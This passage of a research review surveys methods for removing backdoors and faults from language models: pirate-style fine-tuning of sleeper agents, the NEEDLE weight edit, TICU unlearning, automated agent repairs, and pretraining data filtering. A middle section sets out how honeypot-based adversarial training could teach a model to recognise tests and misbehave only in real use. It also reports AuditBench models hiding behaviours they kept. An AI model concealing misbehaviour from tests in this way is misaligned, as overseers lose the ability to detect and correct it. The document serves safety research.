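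The researchers tried two repairs, both using supervised fine-tuning on everyday requests from Alpaca, a public instruction set. A Qwen model wrote the answers, either in its usual helpful manner or in the voice of a pirate. A repair counted as a success only if the repaired model kept most of its ability on MMLU, maths problems and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit.

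| Model | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, version A | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B, version B | Still active | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B, version C | Still active | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version A | Still active | Backdoor mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version B | Still active | Still active |

The versions differ in how the backdoor was planted. For three other sleeper agents, built by other people, fine-tuning on helpful answers was enough to remove the backdoor, and the models lost little ability.

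Training the model to answer like a pirate works better than training it on helpful answers. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spreads to prompts with the trigger. Helpful answers require much less change, because the model already gives them when there is no trigger. In SFT, the push on the score of the next word is one minus the probability that the model already gives that word. A helpful word with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while a pirate's word with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. Pirate answers therefore require a large change on every training prompt, and the easiest such change may be one that applies to all prompts, including those with the trigger.

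The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a large effect. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models within 32 steps, or about 2,500 examples. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models it might never have worked. Someone who stopped after 300 steps at the lower rate would have concluded that the backdoor resists this kind of training.

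These learning rates are higher than usual for models of this size, and the researchers describe the resulting loss of ability as fairly substantial. They think a major cause was training on answers from an unrelated family of models. IFEval scores fell most, partly because the models often switch to pirate speech when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. On the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, the researchers also tried training all the weights on pirate answers, at a much lower rate. When they raised that rate from 0.00003 to 0.00005, the backdoor behaviour dropped to about half of triggered prompts, but the maths score fell by more than 20 per cent.

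The researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but another of their results gives some reason for doubt. When they trained a repaired model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it. Most data for improving a model's abilities is also in a normal voice, so training on it could have the same effect.

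In several runs on helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared or faded early in training and then returned as training continued on the same data. This was much rarer with pirate answers. High learning rates don't fully explain it, and the researchers couldn't predict or prevent it. A developer who stops training as soon as the behaviour disappears could easily mistake such a run for a successful repair.

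The researchers did not test adversarial training. Their results weaken the claim that sleeper agents resist all ordinary training, but they can't show whether adversarial training would have worked better, or whether its fix would have lasted after the return to a normal voice. The researchers also predict that pirate training would work on Anthropic's original models, which they didn't have.

### Cutting a direction out of the weights

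Fine-tuning changes any weights that help reduce the loss, and many of these may have nothing to do with the fault. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* describes NEEDLE, a more selective repair that doesn't use gradient descent. Like BEEAR, it relies on the trigger shifting the activations in much the same direction for every prompt. If the later layers can no longer produce any output in that direction, the trigger should lose its effect.

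The difficulty is that this direction partly overlaps with the directions that lead the model to refuse harmful requests. On Gemma, deleting the direction for one backdoor raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore protects refusal as it makes the edit:

1. It runs the model on 100 ordinary prompts, with and without the trigger, and averages the activations over the answers. The difference between the two averages, after a small correction and rescaling to length 1, is the backdoor direction b.
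2. It compares 100 refusals with 100 compliant answers to harmful requests. The average difference, together with the three main ways in which individual pairs depart from it, gives four refusal directions, R.
3. From layer 12 to layer 34, it edits each matrix W that writes into the residual stream:

W* = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = b − R Rᵀ b

4. Each edit changes what later layers receive, which can disturb refusal again. After each layer, a regression finds a small further change that restores the refusal part of the activations.

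The vector u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. Subtracting a multiple of u from each layer's output leaves the refusal part of that output unchanged, and the multiple is the one that makes the output's component along b zero.

In two dimensions, suppose refusal lies along (1, 0), the backdoor lies along (0.6, 0.8), and a layer outputs (2, 1). The output's component along the backdoor is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Deleting this component leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the refusal part falls from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE instead subtracts along (0, 0.8), which leaves (2, −1.5). The backdoor component is then 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and the refusal part is still 2.

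The drawback of this protection is that the output moved by 2.5 instead of 2. In general, the movement grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the overlap between the backdoor and refusal directions. For a backdoor that makes Qwen refuse harmless requests, the paper reports an average overlap of 0.86, which would make the movement about twice as large.

The tests covered six backdoors in each of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which have about 4 billion parameters each. The trigger was either the made-up word "BadMagic" or a statement of the current year, and the model responded by insulting the user, refusing a harmless request or putting a secret key into code. The most informative comparison is with overwrite SFT (OSFT), which adds the known trigger to 100 general requests and trains the model to answer them normally. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that still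 produced the planted behaviour.

| Planted behaviour and trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, OSFT | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, OSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 3.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult, year | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusal, word | 0.0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal, year | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Key in code, word | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 85.5% |
| Key in code, year | 0.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

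NEEDLE has the better average, at 1.7 per cent on Gemma and 5.0 per cent on Qwen, compared with 29.4 and 29.6 per cent for OSFT. But its lead comes entirely from the code backdoors. On the other four backdoors, ordinary fine-tuning on 100 examples with the trigger does as well or better in nearly every case.

The two code backdoors respond only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. OSFT used the same general examples against every backdoor, while NEEDLE used coding prompts to estimate the direction for these two. Training on a hundred coding requests might therefore have made OSFT effective against them. The comparison shows how badly fine-tuning can fail when its examples meet only one of a backdoor's two conditions.

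NEEDLE had a clearer advantage in side effects. When OSFT repaired the refusal backdoors, the share of harmful answers rose by 12 to 19 points, probably because the model learned to refuse less in general. With NEEDLE it rose by 2 to 9 points. NEEDLE reduced the models' ability by less than 1 per cent on average, and it changed their ordinary answers less than any other method in the comparison.

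The three remaining methods did not have the trigger. SFT on the same 100 requests without the trigger left the backdoors working on 69 per cent of triggered prompts for Gemma and 65 per cent for Qwen, though the Llama experiments used far more data. CROW, which perturbs the embeddings and trains the model's layers to stay consistent with one another, comes closest to adversarial training. It cut the rate to 5 per cent on Gemma but also reduced the model's ability by nearly 15 per cent, and it left the rate at 63 per cent on Qwen. BD-VAX, which plants new backdoors in copies of the model to learn which components to suppress, left the rate at 38 per cent on Gemma and 28 per cent on Qwen.

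NEEDLE needs the exact trigger and the rule for placing it in a prompt, but not the poisoned training data or a clean copy of the model. It also worked on a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, where it cut one of the insult backdoors from 100 to 0.5 per cent. The paper leaves to future work whether a backdoor returns after further training. The edit doesn't change the first 11 layers, so whatever recognises the trigger there may still be in place, and a little training might reconnect it to the old response.

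### Specifying what the model should do instead

Gradient-ascent unlearning penalises the unwanted output without specifying the correct one. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how this can redirect a backdoor without disabling it. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label news stories as sport with a probability of 0.90, leaving 0.07 for world news, 0.02 for business and 0.01 for science. A step of gradient ascent lowers the score for sport and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability, so world news gains seven times as much as science. After enough steps, the trigger may make the classifier answer "world news" instead, and a test that counts only the attacker's label would show the backdoor as fully removed.

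Language models have a similar problem at the level of single words. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, found that one loss of this kind, even combined with ordinary training on acceptable words, made models repeat words 17 times as often on one dataset and 38 times as often on another. They define the smallest adequate change as setting the probability of each unwanted word to zero and scaling up the rest so that they sum to one. If three possible next words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is unwanted, the new target is 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Training moves the model towards that target and holds it to its old probabilities everywhere else. The method trains on faults that someone has marked in the model's own output, so it can address a backdoor only if the trigger has already produced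 the behaviour.

Chapagain and colleagues use a different target, which is whatever the model predicts without the trigger. Their method, TICU, makes a copy of each clean text with the trigger added and minimises

L = L_clean + KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) + 0.1 (1 − cos(h, h′)) + 0.05 ‖θ − θ₀‖²

L_clean is the ordinary loss on clean text. p and q are the predictions without and with the trigger, and the two KL terms are zero only when p and q are equal. The cosine term likewise penalises differences between the internal representations h and h′. The last term keeps the weights θ close to those of the faulty model, θ₀. Adversarial training would search for the trigger that makes p and q differ most, whereas TICU draws triggers from an estimate made beforehand.

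TICU estimates the trigger from the poisoned training data. A clustering method picks out suspicious examples, and TICU takes the words, phrases or sentence patterns that are unusually common in them. This suits a developer who still has the training data but doesn't know the trigger, while NEEDLE suits one who knows the trigger but no longer has the data. Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the detection was, so their results don't separate detection errors from repair errors.

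TICU was tested on five language models, three text classification tasks and three kinds of trigger. The main measure was the gap in accuracy on triggered text between the repaired model and a model trained from scratch on clean data. TICU had the smallest gap in 30 of the 45 combinations. For Llama 2 on film reviews, with a rare sentence structure as the trigger, the gap was 0.4 points, compared with 12.1 for the next-best method, whose results varied widely between runs. With the same kind of trigger on news stories, Mistral, another model with 7 billion parameters, was still about 32 points less accurate than the clean model after repair with TICU. Other methods often did better on the narrower measure of how often texts still got the attacker's label.

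These are classifiers with two or four possible answers. In a chat model, a trigger can change a long answer in many ways, and Chapagain and colleagues leave that case to later work.

### Repairs found by automated researchers

The experiments so far repaired deliberately planted faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten faults that models already had, including deception, jailbreaks, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). They matched each fault with an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that showed it clearly. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for repairs.

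Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour per attempt and shared their results. They could not use a stronger model to write the training data. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. A repair's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if even one benchmark fails to improve.

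For all ten faults, the leading repair also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The repairs selected for further testing reduced the fault in nearly all simulated conversations in which another model tried to provoke it, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison was uneven, though, because the humans couldn't revise the ideas they submitted, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

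Nearly all of the most common proposals were ordinary methods that don't require an adversary. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of proposals were to train the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself. For power seeking, 95 per cent were to use preference optimisation, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the direction that controls refusal, and later moved to preference optimisation when it scored better.

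These are shares of proposals, so they show what the agents tried most, not which method worked best for each fault. Chen and colleagues also found that the agents settled on whatever dominated the published literature, so a method's popularity is weak evidence that it is the best available. The study wasn't designed to compare ordinary with adversarial training, but it does show that repairs can carry over to unfamiliar tests when the developer has several good measures of a fault. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the repair did not generalise.

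The main drawback was again a loss of ability. IFEval scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the repair for reward hacking lowered the score on a school mathematics test by 10 points. The study's safeguard rejected a method only if the loss was statistically significant, which at these sample sizes required a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points on IFEval.

A second experiment was closer to what a developer of frontier models would do. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could choose the training examples but not the method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised the model's score to 65 per cent, using some 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. The released version scored 72 per cent. Sonnet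 had been trying to improve the model's score on the same simulated conversations used for this result, so the 65 per cent may overstate how well the repair worked. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system with a similar approach, an agent that used safety fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one family of jailbreaks with little human help.

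### When a developer can do without an adversary

Adversarial training searches for inputs that cause the unwanted behaviour, so it has little left to find if the developer already knows the trigger. Fine-tuning on prompts that contain the trigger, or editing the weights directly, will usually stop the behaviour in ordinary use, provided that the training examples cover everything else the behaviour depends on. An unknown trigger is less of an obstacle if the developer has the poisoned data or can use a detection method to recover the trigger from the model, but any mistake at that stage carries over into the repair.

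Removing faults that have no trigger requires good measurements instead. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare faults often have no benchmark, so an automated researcher has no score to improve. Of these methods, only pirate training needed neither the trigger nor a description of the fault. But it made every answer unusable for most purposes, and undoing that damage brought the fault back.

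Developers can tolerate more or less loss of ability depending on what the model is for. A ten-point fall in instruction-following may be acceptable in a model that only sorts messages, but not in an agent whose users rely on it to stay within their instructions. If the trigger is known, a narrow edit is more attractive for such an agent than broad fine-tuning. If it isn't, the developer has to weigh the damage from broad fine-tuning against the damage an adversary would do.

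## The case that adversarial training teaches concealment

Critics of adversarial training worry that it may teach a model to misbehave only where the developer isn't looking, since training can only correct the misbehaviour that the developer catches. Ordinary benchmarks can measure how much ability the model loses through the training, but they can miss this kind of concealment.

### Three ways to pass the same test

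The worry is greatest for a model that behaves badly only when it is unlikely to be caught. A developer can look for such behaviour with honeypots, which are test situations that look like real chances to misbehave unnoticed. When the model misbehaves in one, the developer trains it to behave well there and then looks for new honeypots that still cause it to misbehave. This is adversarial training in which the adversary searches for convincing situations instead of small perturbations.

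Adversarial training can make the model better behaved everywhere. It can also make the model more likely to mistake real opportunities to misbehave for tests, and so pass them up. Or it can make the model better at telling tests from real use, in which case the misbehaviour continues in real use. A single round may produce a mixture of these effects.

Removing a behaviour is hard to tell apart from concealing it. As a toy example, suppose a model estimates the probability that it is being tested, and misbehaves whenever the estimate is below some threshold.

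| | Threshold | Estimate in a honeypot | Estimate in real use | Misbehaves in a honeypot | Misbehaves in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Better behaviour | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | No | No |
| General suspicion | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | No | No |
| Test recognition | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | No | Yes |

The developer sees only behaviour in honeypots, which is the same in the last three rows. The training loss comes from honeypots too, so it doesn't favour better behaviour over test recognition. A real network could pass without computing any such estimate, by overfitting to some surface feature that the honeypots share.

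General suspicion is useful to the developer but less secure than better behaviour. In the example, any evidence that lowered the model's estimate in real use from 0.6 to below 0.5 would bring the misbehaviour back.

Test recognition is especially hard to notice because once the model has learned to behave well in a honeypot, that honeypot no longer exposes the fault. With each round of training, new honeypots that work become harder to find. When the developer eventually finds none, the fault may be gone, or the model may only have learned to recognise every kind of honeypot the developer knows how to build.

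Keeping some honeypots out of the training helps, but they become less reliable as a test if the developer uses them to choose between repairs. If each failed repair independently has a 10 per cent chance of passing the reserved test by luck, a developer who tries 20 of them has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing at least one pass.

Tests can miss rare misbehaviour even when the model doesn't recognise them as tests. A model that misbehaves at one opportunity in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of passing all of 1,000 honeypot tests. In a million real opportunities, it would misbehave about 100 times.

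The argument shows that concealment is possible and would be hard to detect, but not that it is the usual result. Whether it is depends on which change is easiest for the network to learn, and researchers can investigate this by training a model on one kind of honeypot and testing it on another. Much simpler models provide the clearest measurements of a network passing the test used in training while keeping what that test was meant to detect.

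### An adversary at chance level

Elazar and Goldberg studied classifiers that read tweets. They wanted training to remove information about the author's race, gender or age from the encoder's representation of a tweet, and they used an adversary to test for that information. They trained the encoder against the adversary from the start rather than repairing a finished model, but the experiment still shows how far a developer can rely on the adversary's score.

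They used two tasks with no inherent connection to these attributes. One was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. They first deleted the emojis and mentions from the text.

The race labels came from a collection of 59 million tweets, whose compilers had inferred whether each tweet's author wrote African-American or Standard American English from location and wording. For gender and age (18 to 34, or 35 and over), Elazar and Goldberg used tweets from 436 people whose details annotators had looked up. Each experiment had at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time.

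The encoder was a small recurrent network, which reads a tweet one word at a time. Gradient reversal trained it to make the adversary fail. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets. The attribute should have been hardest to recover in this case, because the adversarial training was meant to remove it from exactly those representations.

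With sentiment as the task and race as the attribute, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 per cent after 50 passes through the data, while the attacker's was 56.0 per cent. The attacker's accuracy was higher, at 59.7 per cent, on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, after adversarial training |
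|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training did remove some of the information. It eliminated 59 per cent of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the first row, but only 16 per cent for gender. The adversary's own accuracy was around 50 per cent in all four experiments, so anyone who relied on it would have counted each one as a complete success. Elazar and Goldberg note that an earlier study of private text representations, by Li and colleagues (2018), had reported only the adversary's own accuracy.

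They found the gap surprising and tested whether the encoder had learned to defeat the adversary only on the tweets used in training. When they trained attackers on 90 per cent of those tweets and tested them on the rest, accuracy was still between 58 and 64 per cent, so the information had remained even in the training data.

Another possible cause is that the encoder kept changing how it represented the groups while the adversary was training. Suppose the encoder represents one group with +1 and the other with −1. The adversary learns that +1 means the first group, and the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to swap the signs. The adversary is then wrong every time until it learns the new code, after which the signs can swap again. Its average accuracy may be near 50 per cent even though the representation always separates the two groups perfectly. An attacker trained on the frozen encoder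 can recover the group because the code no longer changes.

In the experiment, the adversary's accuracy fluctuated around chance, as the moving-target explanation would predict. However, Elazar and Goldberg also tried resetting the adversary at intervals and giving it a head start before the encoder began to respond. Neither worked better than their other methods, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

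Rare words seem to be part of the reason attackers can still recover race after adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment ten times and collected the tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified correctly. Those tweets contained rarer words than the tweets on which the attackers were evenly split. When a word appears only a few times, training has few chances to remove its association with a group.

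Most of the information came through the recurrent part of the encoder, which combines the words. The attacker scored 67.8 per cent when the researchers joined the recurrent part of an unprotected encoder to the word embeddings of a protected one, and 59.3 per cent when they joined a protected recurrent part to unprotected embeddings.

### Stronger adversaries, and more of them

The adversary may have been too weak. It had a single hidden layer of 300 units, and a stronger one might have detected what the attacker did. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by enlarging the adversary, giving its loss more weight, and training against several adversaries with different random starting weights. The table shows the attacker's accuracy for some of these settings. Race is paired with the sentiment task, and gender and age with the mention task.

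| Adversary used in training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One, 300 units | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| One, 8,000 units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| One, 300 units, 1.5 times the weight | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Five, 300 units each | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Using five adversaries was the only change that improved on the standard setting for all three attributes. A larger adversary helped with gender but not with race. For age, the attacker was slightly more accurate with the largest adversary than with none.

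Giving the same adversary more weight could make its score more misleading. For race, tripling the weight raised the attacker's accuracy to 60.2 per cent while the adversary stayed at chance, so the gap between them grew from about five percentage points to ten. For gender and age, heavier weights usually narrowed the gap.

Stronger adversaries also made training unstable. When the adversary's weight was five times as large, the sentiment classifier never did better than guessing. With five adversaries, it learned nothing about the task during the first five passes through the data, and with ten it never learned the task.

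Real data is rarely so well balanced, so Elazar and Goldberg also tested data in which race was correlated with sentiment. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5 per cent without an adversary and 60.6 per cent with the standard one. Larger adversaries did worse than the standard one, leaving the attacker's accuracy between 64 and 69 per cent, and using two adversaries left it at 70.8 per cent. Using five lowered it to 58.6 per cent.

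These results partly support the reply. Five adversaries left less for the attacker to find, which suggests that poor coverage explains some of the leak. Han and colleagues' later success with adversaries that had to rely on different features also suggests this. But no setting stopped the leak completely, and a developer couldn't have known from the adversary's own accuracy which settings had helped. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that this accuracy "cannot be trusted" and that developers should check it with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

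*BLIND* (2022), which describes a way to reduce bias without demographic labels, reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical in its setting. It also reports that later methods for removing demographic information leak less of it than adversarial training does.

### What a successful attacker proves

An attacker's success can also be misleading, because the attacker may have found a pattern that exists only in one sample of data. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested this for gender and age in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They first tested attackers on tweets by people who didn't appear in the training data. After adversarial training, the attackers predicted gender correctly for 53.7 per cent of these tweets and age for 53.5 per cent, still significantly better than chance.

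The same attackers lost most of their advantage on other collections of text. Accuracy for gender was 52.6 per cent on tweets by 100 new authors, which was not significantly different from guessing, and 49.3 per cent on hotel reviews. The main exception was age in blog posts, at 55.1 per cent. Attackers also recovered almost nothing on the new collections from encoders trained without an adversary, so there may have been little lasting information about gender or age to remove.

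Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had mostly learned accidental correlations. They don't conclude that adversarial training works, and they didn't retest race, where the original leak was largest. The finding that an adversary can perform at chance while a similar classifier succeeds on the same data still stands. But the gender and age results are weak evidence that a classifier would keep using hidden information about new people.

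Recent studies with better tests still find that some information remains. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove information about sex and race from models for five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They then trained five kinds of independent classifier on each model's representations. They scored each classifier by the chance that it would rank a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and took the best score. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

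No method removed the information completely. The best one, which doesn't use an adversary, left scores between 0.52 and 0.58 on the tabular data and cut the score on the X-rays from 0.98 to a little over 0.6.

Parikh and colleagues also argue that removing all demographic information is the wrong goal when an outcome is more common in one group. If 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other have a disease, and a model's predictions are independent of group, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points. They suspect that earlier methods made models fairer partly because those methods left some of the demographic information in place.

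In the tweet experiments, an attacker's success shows that the information is available, but not that the classifier uses it to treat people differently. The experiments show that a repaired network can pass the test used in the repair and still retain information, but a separate test is needed to tell whether that information does any harm.

### Backdoors that training strengthened

Researchers can measure unwanted behaviour directly when it is a backdoor in a language model. According to Casper and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues found in January 2024 that adversarial training could strengthen a language model's backdoor instead of removing it. Casper and colleagues saw similar cases when they tried to remove keyword backdoors from Llama 2.

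Casper and colleagues planted each backdoor by corrupting 25 desirable training examples. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing either its word embeddings or the activations at the fourth of its 32 layers. None of these 10,000 examples contained a trigger. They measured each backdoor by the model's loss on the planted responses, which rises as the backdoor weakens.

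In some runs on each of the two datasets, the loss fell instead. This depended on the settings and on when training stopped, so a developer who stopped at the wrong moment could have strengthened the backdoor. Measurements on desirable text wouldn't have revealed this, because the keywords never appeared there.

This experiment is weak evidence that adversarial training teaches concealment. Its control, which perturbed activations at random instead of searching for failures, also strengthened backdoors. The cause may therefore be something all three methods shared, such as the training data. The planted responses were attached to desirable examples, and further training on similar examples might have reinforced them. None of the three methods was fine-tuning without perturbations, so comparing them can't show whether this happened.

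Casper and colleagues attribute the harm to poorly configured training. Their untargeted latent adversary attacked only one layer and may have missed the states that the triggers produce. Later targeted adversaries greatly weakened backdoors in models of the same size.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that when adversarial training targeted models' admissions of hidden behaviours, the models made fewer admissions but kept the behaviours. This is concealment, but the training rewarded it directly, and the result doesn't show that training against the behaviours themselves would have the same effect.

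Weak, narrow or fixed adversaries could also explain much of the other evidence. If poor coverage is the cause, a wider and more varied search should reduce the failures that independent tests find, as five adversaries did on the tweets. If networks generally tend to learn the tests, those failures would remain after a wider search, even as the network did better against the adversary used in training. Either way, a developer who looks only at results against that adversary would wrongly think the repair had worked.

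## The case for keeping the behaviour out during pretraining

All the repairs described so far start from a network that has already learned the behaviour. Some researchers think that is too late and would rather the model never learned it. Ordinary training spreads what a model learns across weights that it also needs for other things, so later training may hide an ability without removing it.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that directly supports keeping unwanted behaviour out during pretraining. The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. To remove the bilingual model's Korean, they trained it to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual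 one learned it much faster. A third network, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The results were similar when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. All three networks gave nearly the same answers before the retraining, so the bilingual model's head start must have come from something still in its weights.

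### Filtering the training documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried to keep models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning certain knowledge during pretraining. They used the topics of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, as a harmless stand-in for knowledge related to biological weapons.

Their filter has two stages. A language model first compiled a list of technical terms from scientific papers on the unwanted topics, and a simple program searched every training document for them. About 92 per cent of the documents passed this search and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then checked the rest and removed those that seemed to be about the unwanted topics. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged.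 They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, using some documents twice for the filtered models to reach that total.

Building and running the full filter took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model. A version that used the classifier only in the last stage of pretraining took 0.61 per cent.

The strict filter lowered the score on the unwanted topics from 36.3 to 24.4 per cent, about what guessing would give, when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. When the model could see the alternatives, the score fell only from 43.0 to 35.4 per cent, perhaps because models learn tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Average performance on general tests hardly changed, going from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent.

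The researchers compared filtering with two safeguards that they added to the unfiltered model after pretraining: circuit breaking, which acts on the model's internal representations, and circuit breaking with LAT. At first filtering and these safeguards worked about equally well, but filtering held up better when the researchers trained the models on papers about the unwanted topics. The filtered models still resisted learning this material after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times the resistance of the post-training safeguards by the researchers' estimate. Even training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, with or without LAT, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

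This counts against LAT for removing knowledge, at least with the settings used here. But the researchers concede that 305 million tokens, only about 0.06 per cent of the number used in pretraining, isn't a very large amount. They suspect that good data would be harder to obtain than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information about the unwanted topics when that information is in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions on these topics and supplied with each one the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the summaries in this way, and a model with both defences resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either alone. However, no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

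In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) report that the filtered model's advantage could vanish or even reverse in short training runs on the same released models, so missing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow recovery.

### Cutting words, and training against what was cut

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. If an article about growing vegetables in water contains one sentence on food poisoning, removing that sentence means removing the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data in which a placeholder replaced each medical token.

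The effect grew with model size. The largest model predicted medical text no better than a model trained on unfiltered data with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

They also measured how much training on medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one. For comparison, they used RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a trained model's internal representations of unwanted text towards a random direction. The largest models needed 13 times as many tokens to recover after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* found a much larger advantage for document filtering, although the two studies used different subjects, models and measures.

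Filtering also does not train the model against the unwanted subject, which the model can still partly learn from the remaining text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore trains against the subject, in this case medicine, during pretraining. It removes the most medical 20 per cent of the text and trains on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step that raises the loss on documents from the most medical 5 per cent.

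This is gradient ascent, which badly damaged Qwen3-4B when He and colleagues used it to repair the cheating model. It does much less damage here, possibly because ordinary training resumes after each step and maintains the model's other abilities. The method doesn't search for the conditions that bring out the knowledge, so it isn't adversarial training.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. RMU started from the model with document filtering.

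| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovery took about 20 times as much data after suppression during pretraining as after filtering alone. Unlearning after pretraining increased the data needed by less than half. The side effects were modest. On exam questions, DETER raised the loss by 4.09 for medicine, 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for other subjects, while filtering alone raised the biology loss by 0.44.

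Though 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010 per cent of the tokens the model was pretrained on, every model in the comparison recovered. When Glarou and Jaggi extended the medical training, the DETER model stayed worse at medical questions than the document-filtered model but ended level with the token-filtered one.

A small technical choice could also make the suppression look far stronger than it was. Training software uses running averages of past gradients to decide each step. When the ordinary and suppressing steps shared these averages, a 113-million-parameter model's loss on medical papers rose by 11.0, compared with 0.5 when the averages were separate. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining, and the model had also become almost useless on biology text. Suppression applied during pretraining can therefore still be easy to reverse.

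### Storing knowledge in separable parts

With filtering, a developer must decide before training what the model mustn't know. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes models, called NULLs, that let the developer postpone part of that decision. NULLs learn everything but store what is specific to each source, such as one article or one publisher, in neurons that the developer can later switch off.

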